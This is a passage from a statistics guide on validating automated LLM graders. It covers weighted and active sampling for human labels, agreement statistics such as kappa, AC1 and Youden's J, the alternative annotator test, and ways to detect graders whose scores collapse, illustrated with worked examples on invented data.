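When groups have different chances of selection, each label needs a weight equal to one divided by its output's chance of selection. If an output had a one in ten chance, its label represents ten outputs. In the following invented data, grader A passed 1,560 of the 2,000 answers and failed 440. The team expects most of the bad answers to be among the 440, so it labels 40 of those and 20 of the rest.

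| Grader A's verdict | Answers | Labelled | Weight | Human label: pass | Human label: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 440 | 40 | 11 | 12 | 28 |
| Pass | 1,560 | 20 | 78 | 19 | 1 |

Without weights, the sample suggests a pass rate of 31/60, or 52%. Specificity appears to be 28/29 = 0.97 and sensitivity 19/31 = 0.61. All three are badly off. With weights, they become:

- pass rate = (12 × 11 + 19 × 78) / 2,000 = 1,614 / 2,000 = 81%
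- specificity = (28 × 11) / (28 × 11 + 1 × 78) = 308 / 386 = 0.80
- sensitivity = (19 × 78) / 1,614 = 0.92

These are close to the 80%, 0.75 and 0.92 from the random sample.

The weights remove the bias but not the effect of chance. This sample contains 29 bad answers instead of 12, yet the specificity estimate depends heavily on the one bad answer that the grader passed, because it counts as 78. The estimate would be 0.66 if the raters had found two such answers and 1 if they had found none. Oversampling the answers that grader A failed has made the estimate of its specificity less certain. The standard error, a measure of typical sampling error, is about 0.16, compared with about 0.12 for 60 random labels.

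This happens because the failures a grader misses are always among the outputs it passed. To estimate the pass rate, Neyman allocation based on the variation in this table would assign 38 labels to passed answers and 22 to failed ones. Other sources of suspicion, such as user complaints or a different grader, are more useful for finding missed failures because they can lead raters to bad answers that grader A passed.

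*Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) drew 15 items from each of nine models and spread them across the levels of the grader's scores, so that experts could check the grader on both strong and weak models and on both common and uncommon scores. That is a good reason to use an uneven sample, but the paper did not weight the results to correct for it. As the paper acknowledges, the results describe the grader's reliability on that sample rather than its average agreement over the benchmark's raw output.

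Uncertainty-driven sampling, also called active sampling, gives an output a higher chance of selection when the grader is less certain about it. The aim is to put more labels where the grader is most likely to be wrong. The team might measure uncertainty by the grader's stated confidence or by how much its answers vary between runs. Each label again needs a weight of one divided by the output's chance of selection, so the team must record those chances when it draws the sample.

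The weights only work if every output had some chance of selection. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a simpler approach in which researchers label only the outputs where the grader's confidence is lowest. Outputs above the cut-off then have no chance of selection, so weighting can't correct for their absence, and the sample won't reveal any mistakes the grader makes with high confidence.

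The active approach in the same paper uses a model to predict the grader's errors and mixes in 10% uniform random sampling for stability. With 60 labels and 2,000 answers, that random share guarantees each answer only a 0.3% chance of being labeled. An answer selected at that rate would have a weight of 333, equal to a sixth of the whole set, so a small sample needs a larger random share.

### Dividing the labels between good and bad outputs

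*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* asks how many good and how many bad outputs to label if the goal is the shortest interval for a pass rate corrected for the grader's errors. Its method begins with a pilot of about ten outputs from each class. To avoid extreme estimates from so few labels, it adds one to each count of correct verdicts and two to each total. Then it divides the budget:

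good outputs to label = m / (1 + (1/p − 1) × √κ)

Here m is the total number of labels, including those from the pilot, and p is the share of all outputs that the grader passes. The ratio κ is the grader's error rate on bad outputs divided by its error rate on good ones.

Suppose grader A catches 8 of 10 bad answers in a pilot and passes all 10 good ones. Its adjusted specificity is 9/12 = 0.75 and its adjusted sensitivity is 11/12 = 0.917, so κ is 0.25/0.083 = 3. If the grader passes 78% of all answers and the budget is 100 labels, the formula assigns 67 to good answers and 33 to bad ones. Good answers get more labels because they are more common, so an error in the sensitivity estimate affects the corrected pass rate more than an equally large error in the specificity estimate.

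The gain is small in this case. The interval for the corrected pass rate would be about 0.19 wide, compared with 0.20 for an even split, and a random sample, with an expected 80 good and 20 bad answers, would do almost as well. A team that mainly wants to estimate specificity should label more bad answers than the formula suggests.

Finding enough bad answers also takes many labels. At a 20% failure rate, a team has to label about 165 random answers to find 33 bad ones, and by then it has about 132 good ones anyway. The team can't search only the answers that the grader failed, because the grader would appear to catch every bad answer found there. The method is most useful when a team already has labelled outputs that it collected without regard to the grader's verdicts.

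In an example from the paper, a grader with a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.9 passes 30% of a very large set of outputs. By the paper's estimate, an interval shorter than 0.1 needs about 200 labels if half are good and half are bad. Unequal allocation shortens the interval further.

That example is unusually favourable. A grader with those error rates would pass 30% of outputs even if all of them were bad, so the corrected pass rate is 0 and the interval can only extend upwards. Even so, putting the same numbers into the paper's formula gives an interval about 0.13 wide with 200 labels. If the grader passed 70% of outputs, the width would be about 0.17, so it is safer to treat 200 labels as a minimum.

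### How many labels better sampling saves

Martinon and colleagues implemented several sampling designs in GLIDE, an open-source Python library. GLIDE uses prediction-powered inference (PPI), which estimates a pass rate from many grader scores and corrects that estimate using a labelled sample. The library can draw uniform, stratified or active samples, or set a labelling rate based on the relative costs of human labels and grader scores. Its active sampler selects outputs for labelling independently of one another, so the number of labels matches the budget only on average.

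The researchers tested the library on R-Judge, a benchmark of 568 conversations between users and AI agents that experts had labelled as safe or risky. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as the grader, overstated the share of risky conversations by about 13 percentage points. In each of 1,000 simulations, they hid all but 100 expert labels and estimated the true share.

| Method | Average width of 90% interval | Number of ordinary labels that 100 labels were worth |
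|---|---|---|
| Labels only, random sample | 0.164 | 100 |
| PPI, random sample | 0.137 | 143 |
| PPI, active sample | 0.135 | 148 |
| PPI, stratified sample | 0.131 | 157 |

Using the grader's scores produced most of the gain, making 100 labels as useful as 143. Better sampling added the equivalent of only 5 to 14 more labels. The stratified version grouped outputs by the benchmark's five subject areas, such as finance and programming, so it needed no measure of the grader's uncertainty.

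The stratified result averaged only 20 labels per subject area. Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 per stratum for the kind of interval they used, and bootstrap methods, which repeatedly resample the data, for smaller samples. By that rule, a team with 60 labels has enough for only one stratum. Their intervals still contained the true share about as often as they should have, but about half of the R-Judge conversations were risky, so the result may not carry over to a 2% failure rate.

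Another weakness of GLIDE's version of Neyman allocation is that it measures variation with the grader's scores, because human labels don't exist yet. A collapsed grader's scores can't show which groups vary most in quality. If the strata are the grader's own pass and fail verdicts, the scores don't vary within either stratum, so the rule can't be used to divide the labels between them.

*Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) selects which outputs people should label to estimate how well a grader's scores correlate with human ones. Other language models score all the outputs, and the method draws 20 random candidate samples. People then label only the sample where the grader's agreement with those models is closest to its agreement with them on the full set. Across 15 datasets and four measures of agreement, the average error was 18.7% lower than with random selection, and the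 method needed 32.5% fewer labels for similar accuracy.

The method gives up the guarantee of an unbiased estimate in exchange for a smaller average error, which can be worthwhile when labels are very scarce. However, it relies on agreement between models to predict agreement with people. If all the models miss the same kind of failure, a sample can appear representative based on their judgments and still contain too few of those failures.

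### Adaptive collection and early stopping

Some teams use the labels they already have to choose which output to label next. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*. They ranked ten language models, and each label was a preference between two models' answers. One of their sampling policies usually compared models near the top of the current ranking, but chose a pair at random 10% of the time.

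Under that policy, 90% intervals based on unweighted human labels contained the true difference only 40% of the time for the worst-affected pair of models, compared with 88% when the labels were weighted. Intervals from a standard version of PPI that ignored the unequal chances of selection contained it 0% of the time.

Adaptive sampling did help when done properly. With 10,000 comparisons, it correctly identified the best model in 52% of trials, compared with 38% for uniform sampling. Adding the grader's predictions raised this to 74%. The preferences came from another AI model, not people, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Sargent and colleagues also report cost reductions of up to 53%, but the savings were on running the models being compared, not on labels, and the largest required a perfect grader.

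*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that selects outputs for human labeling at random until it has at least 30 labels. It then estimates how much human labels vary among outputs with similar grader scores, and gives outputs a higher chance of selection where the labels vary more. Every output keeps at least a fixed minimum chance. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 labels to reach an interval 0.10 wide, roughly 21% fewer than the best competing method, which needed about 1,100.

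Their intervals also remain valid if a team checks the results after every label and stops once the interval is narrow enough. Ordinary intervals do not, because each check is another chance to stop on a lucky result. But this flexibility requires more labels. A team that fixed its sample size in advance would need at most about 385 random labels for an ordinary 95% interval of the same width, even without a grader. With a budget of 60 labels, fixing the number in advance is the better choice, especially since Gao and colleagues' method would use half the budget before it began to adapt.

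## Measuring agreement with the labelled outputs

After collecting the labels, the team has to summarise how well the grader's verdicts match them. Every common statistic misses some kind of error, and the same grader can look excellent on one statistic and useless on another.

### Raw agreement, kappa and AC1

When most outputs are good, raw agreement is a poor measure of how a grader handles bad ones, as the results for graders A and B showed (88% and 82%). It works better when the two verdicts are about equally common. Collot and colleagues accept it for pairwise grading, where the grader picks the better of two answers, because the first answer wins about as often as the second.

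Cohen's kappa subtracts the agreement that would arise by chance if the raters and the grader kept their overall pass rates but handed out verdicts at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the running example, people pass 80% of the answers and grader A passes 78.3%. By chance, both would pass 0.80 × 0.783 = 0.627 of the answers and both would fail 0.20 × 0.217 = 0.043, so chance agreement is 0.67. Grader A's observed agreement is 0.883, so its kappa is (0.883 − 0.67) / (1 − 0.67) = 0.65. For grader B, chance agreement is 0.79 and kappa is (0.817 − 0.79) / (1 − 0.79) = 0.13. A program that passes everything has a kappa of 0.

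Kappa has the drawback of depending on the share of outputs that are bad. In the next table, which uses invented data, only this share changes, while grader A's sensitivity and specificity stay fixed. The table also includes AC1, a statistic that Kilem Gwet proposed as a remedy.

| Share of bad answers | Raw agreement, grader A | Kappa, grader A | AC1, grader A | AC1, program that passes everything |
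|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| 5% | 0.91 | 0.41 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.91 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

Kappa falls from 0.67 to 0.23 while raw agreement rises, even though the grader's error rates stay the same. Collot and colleagues reject kappa partly for this reason. They also argue that kappa measures consistency between two raters, whereas a grader should be compared with the truth. This second argument is weaker when the labels contain errors.

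The fall in kappa reflects a real drop in the share of answers failed by the grader that are bad. In the running example, 9 of the 13 answers that grader A fails (69%) are bad. At a 2% failure rate, only about 16% would be, and a team that planned to read every failed answer would want to know that. Kappa is a reasonable summary for comparing graders on the same labelled sample, but it is a mistake to compare kappas from samples with different failure rates or to apply one fixed cut-off to all of them.

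AC1 uses the same formula as kappa but calculates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two pass rates. For grader A, q is 0.792, chance agreement is 0.33 and AC1 is 0.83. When nearly all verdicts are the same, this formula puts chance agreement near zero. That may be fair for two people who both read the answers carefully, but it is a poor assumption for a grader that might be passing everything. Grader B has an AC1 of 0.77, and once 5% or fewer of the answers are bad, the program that reads nothing scores higher than grader A. AC1 is therefore unsuitable for choosing a grader.

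### Scores on a scale

Many graders return a score from 1 to 5 instead of a verdict, so they can make other kinds of error. In an invented example, people gave eight answers the scores 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5 and 5, and three automated graders scored the same answers.

| Grader's scores | Exact agreement | Pearson and Spearman correlation | Quadratic-weighted kappa | Mean score difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
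| One point too low every time: 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4 | 0% | 1.00 | 0.71 | −1 |
| Pulled towards the middle: 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 50% | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Right on six, badly wrong on two: 5, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 2 | 75% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

Exact agreement and correlation rank the three graders in opposite orders. Pearson correlation measures how closely the two sets of scores follow a straight line, and Spearman correlation does the same for their ranks. Both are suited to ranking, but neither detects constant harshness or leniency, because neither changes if a grader takes a point off every answer.

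A grader used as a training reward needs a further check, because training compares answers to the same question. Its scores could correlate well with people's across a whole dataset merely because it gives low scores to answers on hard questions. To detect this, the team would have to label several answers to each question and calculate the correlation within each question.

Quadratic-weighted kappa (QWK) is the usual statistic in essay scoring:

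QWK = 1 − (mean squared difference between the scores) / (mean squared difference if the scores were paired at random)

QWK squares the differences, so a three-point error counts nine times as much as a one-point error. QWK also falls when the grader is too harsh or too lenient, but the value alone doesn't show which fault lowered it. Rescaling a grader's scores to match the mean and spread of the human scores can raise QWK without improving how the grader ranks the outputs. For example, adding a point to every score from the first grader in the table would raise its QWK from 0.71 to 1.

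The mean score difference is the grader's average score minus the human average. It matters most for estimating a pass rate or an average score. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, so the difference can be small even when the grader makes many errors. With pass-or-fail verdicts, it is the difference in pass rates, which is −2 percentage points for grader A and +18 for grader B.

### Youden's J as the measure for choosing a grader

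Collot and colleagues want a measure that does not change with the share of bad outputs, does not depend on which verdict counts as "positive", and gives both kinds of error equal weight. Raw agreement and kappa change with the share of bad outputs. The F1 score does too, because it ignores outputs that the grader correctly marks as negative. J meets all three requirements, and the difference a grader measures between two systems is J times the true difference. Collot and colleagues prefer to report balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity. It equals (J + 1) / 2, so it ranks graders in the same order as J. Grader A has a balanced accuracy of 0.83 and grader B 0.54.

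A simulation tested this idea with 100,000 cases in which someone had to choose one of three graders to rank five systems. Balanced accuracy picked the grader that ranked the systems best in 75.2% of cases, compared with 67.5% for raw accuracy and 61.7% for F1. The simulated graders had sensitivities and false-alarm rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, so half were worse than guessing. Real candidates are usually more alike, so the advantage could be smaller. The labelled sets also had far more than 60 outputs (800 according to the main text, 2,000 according to the appendix), but balanced accuracy was still the best choice in another simulation with as few as 25 labels.

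J describes how large the measured gap between two systems will be, but not the sampling noise around it. In another of the paper's cases, 200 of 1,000 outputs are violations. One grader catches 50 of them and raises 20 false alarms, for a J of 0.225. The second catches 40 and raises no false alarms, for a J of 0.20. Collot and colleagues prefer the first. But a measured rate has less sampling noise the closer it is to zero, and the second grader flags 4% of outputs, while the first flags 7%. For two systems with violation rates close to 20%, the first grader would need about a third more outputs than the second to detect the same true difference. Since automated grading is cheap, this will rarely determine which grader to use, but a small advantage in J is not a strong reason to prefer a grader.

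J also doesn't show how a grader's errors divide between good and bad outputs. If grader A's two rates were swapped, giving a sensitivity of 0.75 and a specificity of 0.917, J would still be 0.67. Used as a gate on the 2,000 answers, the swapped grader would release about 33 bad answers instead of 100 but block 400 good ones instead of 133. Anyone choosing a gate should look at the two rates separately and decide how serious each kind of error is. Collot and colleagues recommend inspecting the full table of errors as well as the summary.

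Another problem is that a grader's J may vary. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two language models grade the answers that two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, gave to questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark.

| Subject | Grader | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
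| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

The 95% intervals for the difference in J excluded zero for both graders in biology but included it in maths. A team that had measured J only on Qwen's biology answers would have badly overestimated how well either grader could assess Gemma's. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each system, and warns that an interval containing zero does not prove that the error rates are equal. This warning is important for small samples because their intervals are wide. If a team split 60 labels evenly between two systems and the grader performed like grader A on both, the interval for the difference in J would extend about 0.5 in either direction.

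### How wide the intervals are at 60 labels

The table below gives each statistic for the running example with a 95% interval. The interval for raw agreement is exact, the one for J combines Wilson intervals for sensitivity and specificity, and the rest use standard large-sample formulas.

| Statistic | Grader A | Grader B | Program that passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0.88 (0.77 to 0.95) | 0.82 (0.70 to 0.90) | 0.80 |
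| Kappa | 0.65 (0.41 to 0.89) | 0.13 (−0.10 to 0.35) | 0 |
| AC1 | 0.83 (0.69 to 0.96) | 0.77 (0.63 to 0.92) | 0.76 |
| Youden's J | 0.67 (0.36 to 0.84) | 0.08 (−0.02 to 0.35) | 0 |
| Difference in pass rate | −0.02 (−0.10 to 0.07) | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.20 |

Kappa and J separate the two graders better than raw agreement and AC1 do, even though their relative intervals are wider. The two graders' intervals do not overlap at all for kappa or J, but they overlap almost completely for raw agreement and AC1. The 60 labels are enough to show that grader B is far too lenient, but not to show whether grader A's J is mediocre or very good.

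The large-sample formulas are rough for grader B, which caught only one bad answer. A bootstrap avoids the formulas, but resampling the same answers adds no new failures. It is most useful for comparing graders. If each resample keeps both graders' verdicts on an answer together, the interval for the difference between them accounts for some answers being hard for both.

### Acceptance rules from essay scoring

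Educational testers have long had to decide when a program's scores are good enough to use. Williamson, Xi and Breyer published guidelines in 2012 for automated scoring that complements human scoring in high-stakes tests. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, trace three widely used limits to that paper:

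- The QWK or correlation between automated and human scores is at least 0.70.
- Agreement between the program and a person is less than 0.10 below agreement between two people.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the mean score difference divided by the standard deviation of the scores, is less than 0.15.

The reasoning behind 0.70 is that its square is about one half, so the scoring model accounts for roughly half the variance in the scores and the rest is error. This convention does not show how much harm the remaining error would do. It was also originally applied to programs that complement a human rater, who can catch some of their mistakes, whereas a language-model grader often works alone.

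Grader A narrowly fails the first rule because its QWK is 0.65 (with only two verdicts, QWK equals ordinary kappa). It passes the third easily, with a standardised difference of about −0.04, compared with 0.46 for grader B. The second rule needs labels from another person. If two people reached a kappa of 0.72 on these answers, grader A's would be 0.07 lower, which is acceptable. The first two rules can give different results, and the second is more informative because it accounts for how hard the task is for people.

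A program can meet the rules and still score inaccurately. Casabianca and colleagues describe one test question on which a program had a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised difference of only 0.01, but its PRMSE, the measure based on error-free scores, was just 0.25.

Opposite errors in different groups can also cancel out in overall figures. The guidelines include a check on how automated scoring affects subgroups of test takers, and WestEd's *Machines Imitating Humans* recommends calculating correlations and standardised differences for each student group, with extra papers from groups that would otherwise be too small. The organisers of a 2023 competition to score answers from NAEP, the American national school assessment, treated a standardised difference above 0.10 as a sign of bias. For AI outputs, the groups might be the systems under comparison, the languages of the answers, or short and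 long answers.

Sixty labels are too few to apply these limits strictly. A measured correlation of 0.70 has a 95% interval from 0.54 to 0.81. If the grader's scores correlate at 0.70 with human scores and have the same spread, the standardised difference has a margin of error of 0.20, which is larger than the limit of 0.15. For a group of 30 answers the margin is 0.28, and reducing it to 0.10 would take about 230 labels per group. A team can still use the limits to reject a grader like B, but a pass means little without the interval.

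School tests still rely on the same kinds of statistics. The Texas Education Agency's *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study* evaluates its scoring engine by exact agreement, QWK and standardised mean difference. Language-model graders are also compared with human agreement. Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026), in *The black box of AI assessment*, report that two people choose the same essay from a pair about 85% of the time, and that their company's AI graders agree with people 82 to 83% of the time. If chance agreement is 50%, the kappas are 0.70 and about 0.65, a loss well under 0.10. The company sells the assessment and the article gives no intervals, so independent confirmation would be useful.

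### The alternative annotator test

Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, replace fixed limits with a direct comparison between the grader and individual raters. Their alt-test checks whether the grader matches the other raters about as well as one more person would. It requires at least three people to have labelled the same outputs.

1. Leave out one rater. For each output, calculate how well that rater agrees with the remaining ones, and how well the grader does. With categories, this is the share of remaining raters who gave the same label. With numerical scores, it is based on the squared differences.
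2. Count the outputs on which the grader does at least as well as the omitted rater, and those on which the rater does at least as well as the grader. A tie counts for both.
3. Subtract a cost margin from the rater's share, because human labels cost more. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.1 for crowdworkers. A paired t-test then checks whether the grader's share is significantly higher than what remains.
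4. Repeat this for every rater and correct the p-values for multiple testing with the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which allows for tests that depend on one another.
5. Calculate the winning rate, the share of raters for whom the grader's advantage is still significant. The grader passes if this is at least 0.5.

Suppose three experts have labelled 60 answers (invented data). With the first expert left out, the grader does better than that expert on 5 answers, does worse on 8 and ties on 47. Counting ties for both, the grader's share is 52/60 = 0.87 and the expert's is 55/60 = 0.92. With a margin of 0.2, the test is whether the grader is less than 0.2 behind, and the p-value is about 0.008. Suppose the p-values for the other two experts are 0.012 and 0.20. The correction compares the three p-values, from smallest to largest, with limits of 0.009, 0.018 and 0.027. The first two remain significant,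 so the winning rate is 2/3 and the grader passes.

With a margin of 0.15, the first p-value would be about 0.05, and that comparison would no longer count as a win. The margin therefore strongly affects the verdict. When Calderon and colleagues analysed four models, nearly all of them passed on nearly all datasets with margins above 0.3, and nearly all failed with margins below 0.05. The recommended margins also make the test most lenient when the raters are experts, on the grounds that experts are expensive. That is reasonable for routine labelling, but many teams hire experts because mistakes could have serious consequences, and a smaller margin would be safer in those cases. The paper lets researchers justify their own margin, which they should do before seeing the results.

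Calderon and colleagues applied the test to six models, all from 2024 or earlier, on ten datasets. The tasks included labelling sentiment in restaurant reviews, rating summaries, judging emotional support for queer teenagers and scoring features of skin lesions. Two of the models could not process the images that two datasets required, which left 56 combinations of model and dataset. With plain prompts, the models passed in 25 of these. All six passed on star ratings for restaurants, but none passed on SummEval or on MT-Bench, where raters compare two conversations. When four labelled examples were added to the prompt, two models passed on SummEval.

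The alt-test and the essay-scoring rules can give different results. On a dataset of ratings of prompt quality, GPT-4o mini's scores had a correlation of only 0.46 with the human scores, far below the essay-scoring threshold of 0.70, but it passed the alt-test with a winning rate of 0.92. The raters' scores had an average correlation of 0.41 with one another, so even a human rater would not have matched the others closely. A pass on such data means that replacing a rater with the model would do little extra damage, but the labels may still be poor.

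Skewed labels are a more serious weakness. In SummEval, raters gave summaries the top score for consistency with the source 89% of the time. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge that a grader that always gave the top score would pass, because nearly every comparison would be a tie. Similarly, if only 3 of the 60 answers in the running example were bad, a program that marked every answer good would pass the alt-test at a margin of 0.15, even against three perfect raters. The paper's remedy is to weight each output by the inverse of how common its majority label is. The 3 bad answers would then together carry as much weight as the 57 good ones, and the program would fail. This weighted version is the one to use when most outputs are good.

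The test also requires a lot of labelling. Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 outputs and at least 30; with fewer, the team has to replace the t-test with a non-parametric test. Three raters labelling the same 60 outputs would produce 180 labels. The raters should be experts where possible, and the write-up should report how well they agreed, since a team could otherwise make a grader pass by comparing it with careless raters. If only one expert is available, the team can test whether the grader matches that expert better than non-experts do.

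*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the same people label every output, which 11 of its 20 datasets did not meet. Its version repeatedly resamples the outputs, draws three human labels for each and replaces one with the grader's. It then compares agreement in the mixed panels with agreement among people alone, using Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa. By default, the grader may increase disagreement by up to 10%. The margin is zero when people agree perfectly, so the program in the example above, which passes every output, would fail.

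With a standard prompt, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%), and choosing the best prompt for each raised this to 95 (47%). Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of the 20 datasets with at least one prompt, but no model passed on the other four, one of which was about persuasion. One dataset, of images, came with independent correct answers. Of the 9 model-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as people on this dataset, 8 passed, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did. This is encouraging, but it comes from a task on which people are 94% accurate.

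Omar and colleagues suggest using about 100 outputs. They recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, because in their simulations a random grader began to pass once agreement fell below 0.1. Both versions check only whether a grader can stand in for a typical rater. They do not separate missed failures from false alarms, so a team choosing a gate still needs to measure sensitivity and specificity. A grader that passes can still make errors that lead to false findings in a study that uses its scores.

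### Checking against a later outcome

The evidence so far is all concurrent, but essay grading has one example of predictive validation. Christodoulou and Wheadon's company assesses the same children's writing repeatedly, and they expect a child's result in one session to correlate strongly with the result in the next. In what they call a natural experiment, some schools used AI graders and others used human graders, and the correlations between sessions were "remarkably similar" in the two groups. Their article doesn't include the figures.

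This is modest support for the graders. The later outcome is another writing assessment of the same kind, so a lasting but irrelevant feature of the children's writing could produce the same correlation. For example, if a grader rewarded length and some children always wrote long essays, those children's scores would be similar from one session to the next. An outcome that does not depend on the grader, such as marks from teachers who had not seen its scores, would be stronger evidence.

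The comparison with human graders is worth copying, because later outcomes depend on much besides the quality of an output. A user may miss a deadline even when the chatbot's advice was correct. A low correlation between the grader's scores and the outcome is hard to interpret unless the team knows how well careful human labels predict that outcome. With 60 outputs, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.51, so the team could detect only a large difference between how well the grader and people predict the outcome.

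If a grader blocks the answers it fails, users never see them, so the team has no outcomes to show how many would have been useful. The team can solve this by releasing a small random share of the blocked answers where a bad answer does little harm. If a bad answer could do serious harm, the team has to rely on human labels for the blocked answers instead.

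## Recognising a grader that gives nearly every output the same score

In the running example, grader B passed 59 of the 60 labelled answers, and its verdicts were almost worthless. The team could have become suspicious before labelling anything by counting the grader's verdicts across all 2,000 answers. A grader that passes 98% of a large, mixed set of answers has either received very good answers or overlooked the bad ones. The team would still have needed labelled failures to confirm that it was overlooking bad answers.

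### Forms of collapse

Some collapsed graders pass nearly everything. Grader B does, and so did most of the 14 language models that graded programming feedback. On a longer scale, graders this lenient give mostly scores near the top.

A grader can also give too few of the lowest and highest scores. Zhang, Elluri and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters*, had language models score 597 drawings from the Clock Drawing Test, which doctors use to screen for cognitive impairment. The scale runs from 0 (not recognisable as a clock) to 5 (accurate), and the set contained about 100 drawings at each human score. GPT-5 came within one point of the human score on 92% of drawings, about the same as the best image model the researchers trained for the task (91%). But it gave a 1 to 57 of the 97 drawings that humans scored 0, and a 5 to only 22 of the 100 drawings that humans scored 5.

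Zhang and colleagues attribute both results to avoidance of extreme scores. Their figures fit that explanation better at the bottom of the scale than at the top. GPT-5 gave a 0 to about a third of the drawings that deserved a 0 and to only two that deserved a 1, so it could tell the two groups apart but used the lowest score too rarely. At the top, it gave a 5 to 26 drawings that people had scored 4 and to 22 that people had scored 5, which looks more like an inability to distinguish a 4 from a 5. Moving the cut-off between scores could correct the underuse of 0, but it can't separate 4s from 5s if the grader can't tell them apart.

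A grader may collapse on only one rubric item, such as "avoids demographic bias", while its scores on the other items vary normally, and a total score hides this. It may also collapse on only one kind of output, such as answers in one language or subject. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large was nearly uninformative on Gemma's biology answers but not on its maths answers, and a check on the pooled answers would have hidden most of that difference.

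### The same faults in human raters

Psychologists have studied similar faults in human raters for decades. Myford and Wolfe (2003), in *Detecting and measuring rater effects using many-facet Rasch measurement*, explain how to detect five of them. Leniency or severity means scoring too high or too low. Central tendency means overusing the middle of the scale. Randomness means scoring inconsistently. A halo effect occurs when a rater's general impression of a piece of work influences the scores for its separate qualities. Differential leniency or severity affects only some of the people or tasks. Psychologists use the term "restriction of range" for scores that bunch anywhere on the scale, which covers both central tendency and grader B's extreme leniency.

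Jin and Eckes (2022), in *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments*, call severity and leniency arguably the most pervasive and harmful rater effect. For automated graders, giving nearly every output the same score is often worse, because a grader that is merely harsh can still rank outputs. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice-exam essays from 0 to 1,000. The most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human scores and the harshest 189 points below, yet their correlations with those scores were almost the same (0.50 and 0.53). Adding the same number of points to every score would correct the harshest model's average, but it would not make a grader useful if that grader scored nearly every output the same.

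The many-facet Rasch model separates the quality of an output from the habits of whoever scored it. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to summaries scored from 1 to 5:

log [P(score c + 1) / P(score c)] = θ − ρ − δ − τ_c

Here θ is the quality of the summary, ρ is the severity of the grader, δ is how hard it is to earn a high score on the trait being rated, and τ_c is the threshold between score c and the next score up.

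A harsh grader has a high ρ. Central tendency appears in the thresholds, but only if the model gives each grader its own set. *Rater misbehavior*, a page in the manual for the model-fitting program Winsteps, recommends modelling raters with separate thresholds and looking for very high probabilities in the central categories. Suppose a grader's threshold is −3 between scores 3 and 4, and +3 between 4 and 5. If θ − ρ − δ is 0 for an answer, the grader gives it a 4 about 91% of the time. An answer two units better would still get a 4 about 73% of the time.

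The model needs scores from several graders, or on several rubric items, for the same outputs. It measures a grader's severity only relative to the other graders. *Analysis of rater severity on written expression exam using the MFRM* defines a severe rater as one who gives lower scores than expected from other raters' scores for the same people. If five graders are equally lenient, none will look lenient in the results unless human scores are included for comparison.

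### Counting the scores

Four checks need only the grader's scores. In the formulas, p is the share of outputs that received a given score. The "clustered grader" in the table gave 2% of outputs a 3, 92% a 4 and 6% a 5. All the data are invented, and the last column describes a grader that agreed with all 60 human labels.

| Check | Formula | Clustered grader | Grader A | Grader B | Perfect grader |
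|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commonest score | largest p | 0.92 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Entropy, in bits | −Σ p log₂ p | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.72 |
| Standard deviation | √(Σ p × (score − mean)²) | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.13 | 0.40 |
| Tie rate | Σ p² | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.68 |

Entropy measures how evenly a grader spreads its scores. Its maximum is log₂ of the number of possible scores, or 2.32 bits for a five-point scale and 1 bit for pass or fail. The clustered grader's entropy is about a fifth of its maximum. Entropy ignores the distance between scores, so a grader that gives half 4s and half 5s has the same entropy as one that gives half 1s and half 5s. Standard deviation distinguishes the two. The tie rate is the chance that two randomly chosen outputs get the same score, and it matters most for ranking. The clustered grader gives the same score to both outputs in 85% of pairs,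 so it cannot order them.

The team should calculate these figures separately for each rubric item and each kind of output, since pooled figures can hide nearly identical scores within one of them. It should also check whether the grader ever uses the whole scale. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* includes this as a basic check for both human and automated raters.

No universal cut-off makes sense for any of these measures. You can use the counts to identify a grader that needs investigation, but not to establish that a grader works. Grader A's scores are slightly more spread out than the perfect grader's, because it fails 13 answers and only 12 are bad. A grader that tossed a coin would have the highest possible entropy, 1 bit, without reading the answers.

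### Separating differences between outputs from noise

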